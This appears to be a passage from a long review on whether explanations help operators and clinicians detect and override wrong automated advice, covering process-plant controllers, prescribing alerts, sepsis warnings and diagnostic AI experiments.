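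In interviews for *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024), most of the operators thought the model adjusted the important variables by itself to improve its results. A few thought it controlled the process, although it only made forecasts. Operators with little knowledge of AI often took a high importance score to mean that the sensor caused the change, so some were puzzled that past Kappa values were important for forecasting Kappa. Others thought the bands showing the forecast's past accuracy were the range in which they should keep the process. Even after the researchers corrected them, participants generally didn't use the bands to judge the forecast.

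An operator who read a real controller's explanation and mistook a variable's high importance for a cause might respond to a bad forecast by overriding the controller and adjusting the top-ranked variable. That may do nothing or make matters worse.

*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, a follow-up by Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, tried an explanation closer to the operators' own methods. When a process drifts, pulp operators plot several sensors over the last few hours. If that doesn't reveal the cause, they look for a similar episode weeks or months earlier and see what worked. The paper's counterfactual display built on this practice. It found five past episodes in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32, around the usual target of 30, and let the operator compare them with the present.

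Five pulp operators tried the prototype, and four said that the past episodes and importance scores together best helped them understand the forecast. Nearly all used the comparison panel extensively, and some relied mainly on the historical data. The preference for both explanations comes only from a questionnaire and may not reflect what the operators used, since intensive-care doctors' ratings of explanations did not match where they looked. Some of the prototype's sensors also had the wrong names. Still, an operator can check a comparison between the present and a real past episode, and this seems more promising than a ranked list.

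None of the EXPLAIN sessions measured overrides. The software made forecasts without controlling anything, and the 2024 sessions took place outside the control room for safety reasons.

### Faster decisions in a simulated plant

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) measured what people did in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The plant had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. The 48 volunteers were mostly chemical engineering students. All had written procedures on a screen, and 25 also received AI advice.

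The advice came from two programs. One used a network of probabilities, based on the physics of the plant, to identify the fault and choose an action. The other was trained by trial and error to suggest an exact setting. In the first scenario, the automatic control of a tank's nitrogen supply failed. The first program detected that the flow was too low for automatic operation, diagnosed a failed control valve, and recommended switching to manual with a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. The second suggested 5.6. The screen would show the second program's figure only if it fell within the first program's range. Participants also saw the suspected fault, its possible consequences and the recommended actions.

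In the first two scenarios, participants with advice took 61% and 76% less time on average to make their first correction. In the third, a more complicated temperature fault, the differences in speed were not statistically significant.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the advice reduced workload, but their evidence is weak. The overall score on a standard workload questionnaire didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants who received advice reported less frustration and had somewhat lower heart rates, though the heart rate difference was only borderline significant.

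The researchers measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the process is doing and where it is heading, in two ways. A questionnaire after each scenario showed no significant difference between the groups, but the group with advice scored lower on questions asked during the scenario, particularly on monitoring. Eye-tracking results from the same experiment are consistent with the lower scores. In the preprint *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found that participants with advice looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures.

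We should be fairly confident that the advice made people act sooner on the simpler faults, but much less confident that it made the plant safer. The preprint reports better overall performance in the group without AI, but the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), reports better overall performance in the group with AI. Both report nearly the same final consequences for the plant in the two groups.

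The experiment also can't show whether people would reject bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested settings as optimal and counted departures from them as errors, so a participant who rejected a suggestion for good reason would have scored worse on that measure. The same group received both the diagnosis and the instructions on what to do, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation. Participants who found the AI easier to understand tended to have better situation awareness, but this is only a correlation.

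### Operators get worse at running the plant

Advanced control can also weaken the skill that an operator needs after switching it off. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that this would happen, and the Center for Operator Performance, an industry research group, later commissioned a study to measure how quickly the skill declines. Dave Strobhar, the center's founder, described the study in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023).

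James Henry of Lamar University spent about three weeks training engineering students to run a simulated debutaniser, a distillation column that removes butane. The students then had periods of different lengths with advanced control on and off. After one week with it on, they had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to about 30%, and it stayed roughly level even when the controller remained on for six weeks.

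People who learned a task three weeks ago probably forget it faster than people who have done it for ten years. Strobhar expects different numbers for real operators but a similar pattern. His account omits the number of students and the exact definition of accuracy, so the speed of the decline is quite uncertain. The existence of some decline is more believable, since people at plants had suspected it for over a decade and some plants were already switching off their controllers to prevent it.

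The study measured how well people ran the column by hand, not how well they judged the controller, but the two skills are closely related. An operator who no longer knows what a normal response looks like will find it harder to spot a wrong one, and must still run the process by hand after a correct override.

The second problem limits how much any explanation can achieve. In the hypothetical plant from the start of this reference, the useful explanation reduced the loss by 1,000, assuming that every correct override repairs the damage. If operators are out of practice and repair the damage only half the time, the loss is 3,995 without the explanation and 3,495 with it. The explanation then reduces the loss by only 500, although operators detect just as many faults as before.

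Strobhar has seen how much it matters that operators understand the controller. On one unit, the belt broke on a fan that cooled vapour from the top of a column. The operator knew that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, so he manually adjusted the controller to keep the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. On the same type of unit, another operator saw the feed fall and could say only that the controller had done it. The first operator could override one response and leave the rest of the controller running because he could predict what it would do.

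Plants can preserve this skill by switching the controller off for practice, but Chemical Processing's *Next Generation of Operators Need Different Training* reports that this can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in lost revenue. If skill declines within two weeks, an occasional practice week won't be enough. Strobhar suggests that an hour of practice each shift might work better, and his centre planned to test simulators, short lessons and clearer control screens as cheaper alternatives.

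## How do clinicians treat computer alerts in routine care?

Refineries' figures don't show how often operators were right to switch off a controller. Hospitals have better records for prescribing alerts, because the software logs each alert and researchers can use the patient's chart to judge whether the clinician should have followed it.

### What a prescribing alert contains

A prescribing alert appears when a clinician enters a drug order that breaks one of the software's rules. For example, if a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, the doctor sees a message that taking the two drugs together increases the risk of bleeding. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason such as "will monitor" from a list. Other alerts concern a recorded allergy, an unusually high dose, or a drug that needs a lower dose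 because the patient's kidneys work poorly.

Computer alerts in routine care already include a short explanation. Clinicians' responses to them are probably the largest field record of people overriding automated advice that comes with an explanation, although hospitals have seldom varied the explanation to see whether it affects clinicians' decisions.

Many alerts give poor explanations. Health professionals interviewed for *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* complained of too much text, and many found that the alert didn't clearly explain how the interaction worked or how serious it was. An explanation can also be correct but unhelpful. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), pharmacists rated most of one system's alerts as correct in content, but many as irrelevant to the patient.

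When a doctor clicks through an alert without reading it, the log records an override, which doesn't happen when an operator ignores a controller. A high override rate may therefore mean that doctors considered the alerts carefully and rejected bad ones, or that they dismissed good ones without paying attention.

### How many overrides were right?

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians judged whether the overrides were appropriate. They found 83% to 100% of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, but 0% to 84% for drug interaction alerts and 12% to 88% for alerts about kidney function.

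Suppose clinicians override 90% of allergy alerts and 90% of kidney alerts, and every alert they accept is valid. Reviewers find that 97% of the allergy overrides were appropriate but only 29% of the kidney overrides were, which is roughly what two of the studies found.

| Outcome per 1,000 alerts | Allergy | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alert overridden (hit) | 873 | 261 |
| Valid alert overridden (false override) | 27 | 639 |
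| Valid alert accepted (correct acceptance) | 100 | 100 |
| Irrelevant alert accepted (miss) | 0 | 0 |
| False override rate, F | 21% | 86% |

The hospital's main problem with allergy alerts is that 873 are irrelevant. The clinicians reject 639 of 739 valid warnings about kidney function, and some of their patients will probably be harmed. In one intensive-care study in the review, researchers found actual or potential drug harm in 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

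Judgements of whether an override was appropriate are less reliable than they look. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each team wrote its own criteria, which may explain part of the very wide range of results for kidney alerts. Many criteria accepted "will monitor" as a good reason to override, but Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the physicians had monitored the patient, so the true share of appropriate overrides may well be lower.

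More recent override rates vary just as much. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, most often giving the reason "will monitor as recommended". But *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023) reports that physicians overrode only 22% to 29% in another Saudi sample, which contained 46,212 medication alerts. These rates don't show which group of physicians made better decisions.

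Clinicians seem to respond when an alert gives them new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the remaining counts imply that they accepted about 96% when the patient had not.

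Relying on a patient's history is often sensible but can go wrong. Poly and colleagues describe a clinician who overrode an alert about a patient's previous reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had supposedly tolerated the drug, but the patient developed a rash.

### What causes alert fatigue?

People often blame high override rates on alert fatigue without explaining how it works. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time or attention to pick out the relevant alerts, and the other is desensitisation, in which they respond to a new alert at first but gradually get used to it. A hospital could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts and desensitisation by changing how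 alerts look.

Researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. If overload made clinicians reject alerts, acceptance should fall with more work, more complex work and more uninformative alerts. There were too many alerts to check individually for informativeness, so the researchers instead counted alerts that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

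Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, since clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

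Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking acceptance of six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

This is fairly good evidence for overload, but six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. That figure doesn't show that repeats make clinicians careless, because a careful doctor would do the same if the first override was right and nothing had changed.

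*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found a pattern closer to desensitisation at a hospital in Seoul, where alerts appeared beneath the order as the doctor typed, without interrupting the work. Doctors overrode 62% of 2.7 million alerts, and the rate began to climb after about a year. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. But the number of alerts also rose after the first year, and doctors who received more alerts had larger increases, so overload could also explain the rise in overrides.

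Time pressure probably matters too. In *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006), 80% of responding physicians said they were less likely to accept alerts when they were behind schedule. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of the number of visits, but a yearly count can't show whether a clinician was running late when a particular alert appeared.

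*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) describes observations on three cardiac wards in London in 2016. The abstract says prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts, but the counts in the results come to 77 of 119, or 65%. All the alerts were reminders to review an antibiotic or to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Prescribers overrode 14 of 15 clot reminders during ward rounds but 6 of 19 at other times. Junior doctors entered the orders while the round moved on to the next patient, and they usually did the clot assessments in the afternoon.

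The clot reminder could also cause errors. It appeared for every drug and blocked the order until the doctor completed the assessment or selected an override. One doctor, who admitted to "clicking without sometimes looking", forgot to select the override, and a patient's potassium replacement was missing from the orders.

Removing alerts can make the remaining ones more effective. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, from the nursing leaders' organisation AONL, describes a randomised trial in nine intensive care units. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software showed alerts only for high-risk interactions.

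How hard an alert is to bypass also makes a large difference to whether it stops a prescription. At one specialty hospital, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), 97% of mandatory alerts stopped the prescription, compared with 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The three levels covered different problems, so prescribers may have had good reason to ignore more of the reminders.

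### Trials that changed the reason

*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes a test at NYU Langone Health in New York of an alert that prompted doctors to help patients stop smoking. Practices were randomised to alerts with different reasons for doing so, which were the extra revenue from counselling, the quality of care, or the institution's policy.

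In the first round, doctors accepted 27% of the alerts with the financial message, 21% with the quality message and 25% with the policy message. The groups had started from different rates, and after adjustment the differences were not significant. Adding pictures didn't help either. The trial was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, since the odds of acceptance with the financial message could have been from about half to 1.7 times those with the policy message. All three messages gave general reasons for counselling, and none helped a doctor judge whether a particular patient needed it at that visit.

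Nurses mistakenly thought they needed a doctor's signature to order a flu vaccine, so the same team introduced a message explaining that they didn't. The alert still appeared about 23 times per patient per day. The team then removed the "dismiss" button, so that nurses had to order the vaccine or give a reason, and the alert appeared about 8 times per patient per day. This later change wasn't randomised. It reduced interruptions but didn't increase vaccination, with about 88% of patients meeting the vaccination standard at discharge, compared with 91% before.

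*Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (Pharmacy Times, 2013) describes a trial with 1,029 outpatient physicians that came closer to testing an explanation that physicians could check. The alerts warned about drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, and some physicians also saw the patient's latest potassium and kidney test results. Physicians who could see that the patient's potassium was already high were not significantly less likely to prescribe the combination.

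Some of these overrides were probably serious mistakes. Among the patients whose physicians had overridden the alert, researchers checked the charts of the ten with the highest potassium. Four developed excess potassium, and two of them needed hospital treatment. But the trial counted only whether the physician prescribed the combination, so it missed any who responded by lowering the dose or ordering more tests.

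Adding an explanation can also make an alert harder to use. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026) describes the design of an alert about antibiotics for children. The first users found the guidance unclear, so the designers added explicit reasoning. The next users found the alert too wordy, so the designers shortened it.

### Sepsis warnings

Newer alerts predict that a patient is getting worse. Many warn of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses.

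Clinicians reviewed most of the alerts from TREWS, a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts from 469,419 hospital encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

TREWS marked the patient with an icon and didn't interrupt the clinician. Clicking the icon opened a page with the factors behind the alert, the estimated risks of severe sepsis and death, and the treatments already under way. Every clinician had access to this page, so the deployment can't show whether seeing the factors improved their decisions.

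The underlying counts allow a rough estimate of how well clinicians distinguished right alerts from wrong ones. Among evaluated patients, clinicians dismissed 29% of the alerts for those whom researchers later classified as having sepsis, so F was about 0.29. They dismissed about 75% of the alerts for the others, so H was about 0.75 and d' about 1.2. This may overstate their skill, because the classification relied partly on treatment orders, and clinicians who confirm an alert are more likely to place those orders. It may also understate their skill, because some patients may have developed sepsis only after a clinician correctly dismissed the alert.

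*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 6,877 sepsis patients in which those whose clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower. The clinicians' responses were not randomised, and obvious sepsis is probably easier both to confirm and to treat.

Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) cites a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. Kshatri's *From AUC to Action* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality. Good sepsis alerts probably speed up treatment, but these results don't separate the effect of explanations from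 that of the rest of the alert system.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the original Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. Mirugwe thinks TREWS did better largely because clinicians helped design it, but concedes that the two systems differed in several other ways. The gap between 89% and 13% therefore can't be attributed to TREWS's explanations. The two figures also measure different responses, and a nurse may check a patient without acknowledging the alert.

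Epic's updated sepsis model is more accurate but still produces many false alarms. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model at four US health systems with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, so a clinician who dismissed every flag would have been right at least 74% of the time but would have missed every case the model caught.

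*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, another 2026 review, reports that Sepsis Watch, which Duke University developed, has predicted sepsis well across several health systems. That finding doesn't show how often clinicians accepted or dismissed the predictions.

Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of software that called a hospital's rapid response team without waiting for a clinician to accept the alert. The team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse, was called out more often, and fewer inpatients died. This was an association, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed, but a system that calls the team directly at least can't fail because a busy doctor dismissed the alert.

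## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong AI advice?

Hospitals have seldom varied the reasons given in their alerts. Researchers can deliberately include wrong advice in an experiment and vary the explanation, but few studies of clinicians have done both.

### A simulated intensive-care ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward at Imperial College London. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctor examined the patient and chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could revise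 the prescription.

Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. In that scenario, the doctor's role changes from taking advice to something close to supervisory control.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves rather than using a real AI. Each doctor saw four safe and two unsafe recommendations, which gave 152 safe and 76 unsafe trials in total. Unsafe recommendations were extreme under- or overdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first patient always came with safe advice so that the doctors would start with some trust in the system.

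The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. These rates give a d' of about 1.5 and a criterion of about −0.2, so the doctors distinguished unsafe from safe recommendations fairly well and had a slight bias toward stopping recommendations of either kind.

The paper's abstract compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes doctors who let the doses through and asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Doctors asked for help in 36% of the safe trials, so with those requests included, the rate for safe advice would be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors both stopped the doses and asked for help. That would put d' between about 1.0 and 1.8. Asking a senior colleague probably does protect patients, but we can't tell from these figures whether it made the doctors better at telling unsafe advice from safe advice.

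A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, they would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and 2,871 safe ones out of every 10,000. The harm from those false overrides is hard to estimate. Nobody knows the best doses for sepsis, and the doctors' own starting doses varied widely, so many of the overrides would replace one safe dose with another.

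A doctor could refuse to let the AI give a dangerous dose and still prescribe something closer to it. Doctors changed their own prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's doses. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the change in the doctor's dose divided by the gap between the doctor's initial dose and the AI's. A doctor who starts at 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has moved a quarter of the way. On this measure, unsafe advice was not significantly less influential than safe advice. However, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for help.

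The nurse then argued for the AI's doses in one unsafe recommendation per doctor, making up to three scripted attempts. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted doses they had intended to stop.

### Where the doctors looked

The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors. Fixations (pauses of the gaze) on the AI screen averaged 962 when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. According to Nagendran and colleagues, almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few doctors. The doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice either.

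An explanation is supposed to protect the patient by helping the doctor reject unsafe advice. The doctor reads it and notices that it is flawed or doesn't justify the advice. In this experiment, most doctors seem to have rejected the advice without relying on the explanation. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation probably looked wrong as soon as it appeared.

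The doctors rated the explanations highly, except for the training examples, which scored 1.4 out of 4. Their ratings did not match where they looked, and the ratings alone would have given a different impression.

However, the explanations had little chance to help in this experiment. For each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them closely would have done little to help a doctor spot an error. The errors were extreme by design, and the doctors were not under time pressure. No group of doctors saw the advice without explanations, so it is unclear what the explanations contributed to the 83%, if anything.

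### Comparing advice with and without explanations

The same team had already run an experiment with the missing comparison. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed the same two treatments for 16 patients, this time on a computer. For some patients the doctors had no help. For others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's doses, or an AI's doses with a ranked list of the inputs that had mattered most.

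The AI's doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no help, and by 85 ml when shown with the list of inputs. For the vasopressor, the shift was the same with or without the list. So the explanation didn't make the advice more persuasive. This may be because, to several doctors who commented on them, the listed inputs made no physiological sense. The experiment didn't classify the advice as right or wrong, so we can't tell whether the list helped doctors reject bad doses.

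A 2023 trial in JAMA tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong AI advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients whose lungs were failing. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They had the patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, and in most cases an AI model's rating of each diagnosis.

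Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had trained others to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. With a biased model, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in an elderly patient. An attentive clinician could in principle notice this and discount the rating.

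The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that each clinician first diagnosed two cases without AI and then six with it. A standard model assisted with three of the six and a biased model with the other three. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

| AI model | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

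The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the heatmap and by 9.1 points with it. The difference, 2.3 points before rounding, was not statistically significant, as the trade publication Healthcare Dive also noted. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a 2.7-point loss with the heatmap to a 7.2-point gain. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

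This is fairly strong evidence that heatmaps don't protect clinicians against a biased model's errors. It doesn't show that heatmaps do harm, since accuracy rose slightly with them for both biased and unbiased models.

Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to work out what the heatmap means. To do that, they must notice that the colour lies over bone and not lung, realise that thin bones are a sign of age, and suspect that the model is using age as a shortcut. Reading the X-ray directly may well be quicker. The US Food and Drug Administration has called for AI in healthcare to let clinicians review the reasoning behind its output, but a heatmap can meet that request without making the reasoning easy to check.

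The size of the error probably explains much of the contrast with the simulated ward. An intensive-care doctor can easily spot a wildly excessive dose, but a plausible, mistaken rating for pneumonia is harder to notice. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

### Better diagnoses without better overriding

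Some experiments find that explanations make doctors more accurate. This doesn't show that explanations help doctors reject wrong advice, because the improvement could come entirely from accepting more correct advice.

A 2026 radiology experiment has one of the most favourable results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

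Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice don't really support this. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

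| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed | Right diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 91–94% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw the plain diagnosis, so their hit rate was no better. They accepted more of the right diagnoses, which lowered their false override rate. The hit rate comparison is imprecise because GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with the reasoning and five with the plain diagnosis.

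Part of the gain may have come from better advice rather than better explanations. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and GPT-4 got one more case right that way. In one of the paper's examples, a 59-year-old woman had masses in her liver and in an eye that had been blind for years. The ranked list began with metastatic carcinoma and left out melanoma, the correct diagnosis. The step-by-step version named melanoma, citing the long blindness as evidence that the disease had started in the eye.

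Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of whether the advice was right. When they adjusted for whether the advice was right, the step-by-step format still had a significant advantage. When they looked only at cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with the plain diagnosis, and the difference was no longer significant. They point out that this second analysis drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

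The radiologists also showed little sign of checking the reasoning. They accepted correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94% of the time when it was flawed. GPT-4 alone was more accurate on these cases than any group of radiologists, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every diagnosis.

Explanations also helped dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, in which 76 of them judged skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and to clearing harmless lesions, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain is statistically significant, but it was measured across the AI's correct and incorrect predictions together, so it could come entirely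 from dermatologists accepting more of the correct ones.

A similar system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the AI. Its explanations used precise dermatological terms, which may be why doctors liked them. Greater trust helps if doctors were rejecting good advice, but makes things worse if they were already missing the AI's errors.

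*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is also favourable to explanations, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. A participant who accepted all the advice would have had a perfect score, so the experiment couldn't measure how often participants reject wrong advice.

Other experiments found that explanations added little once doctors had the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans each. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the areas that influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias, so we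 should be cautious about favourable results in this field that come from one small study.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against taking the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

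### Experts and beginners

The same explanation can affect experts and beginners differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care doctors. Participants saw an AI's prediction with its confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

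The lay people judged whether each of 12 skin marks was a melanoma or a harmless mole. For every participant, the AI was right about ten marks and wrong about two. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgements without AI.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
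| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Across the two columns, the more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. We would expect this pattern if explanations simply made people more willing to follow the AI.

Overall, lay people still did best with the written explanation, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised their accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so it would improve accuracy overall as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time. But that calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm about a mole as equally bad. If the two errors are weighted realistically, whether the explanation helps depends on which kind the AI makes.

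The errors in the written explanations usually came from applying medical criteria to faint or ambiguous skin features, and rarely from describing features that weren't there. When the AI wrongly called an unusual mole a melanoma, the explanation was that the mole's two halves had different shapes. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but a lay person can't know how much asymmetry should cause concern.

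The doctors had a harder task, which was to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 points on average. DHInsights, a health technology publication, covered the version of the study that appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. According to its article, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the doctors gained 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations.

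Xu and colleagues describe the more experienced doctors as resilient because wrong advice didn't lower their accuracy as it did the lay people's. This is plausible, but the design exaggerates the contrast. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 points, however many wrong diagnoses they accept, while lay people who start at about 70% can lose far more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments are not directly comparable. Counting how often each group accepted the AI's wrong diagnoses would be more informative than measuring the change in accuracy.

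Orson Xu, the lead author, said in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". But in a chest X-ray experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cite in their 2023 paper, explanations improved accuracy among doctors who were not specialists in the task and not among the specialists. Non-specialist doctors may benefit most, since they know enough to follow the explanation but not enough to make the diagnosis alone.

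### Lists, single recommendations and timing

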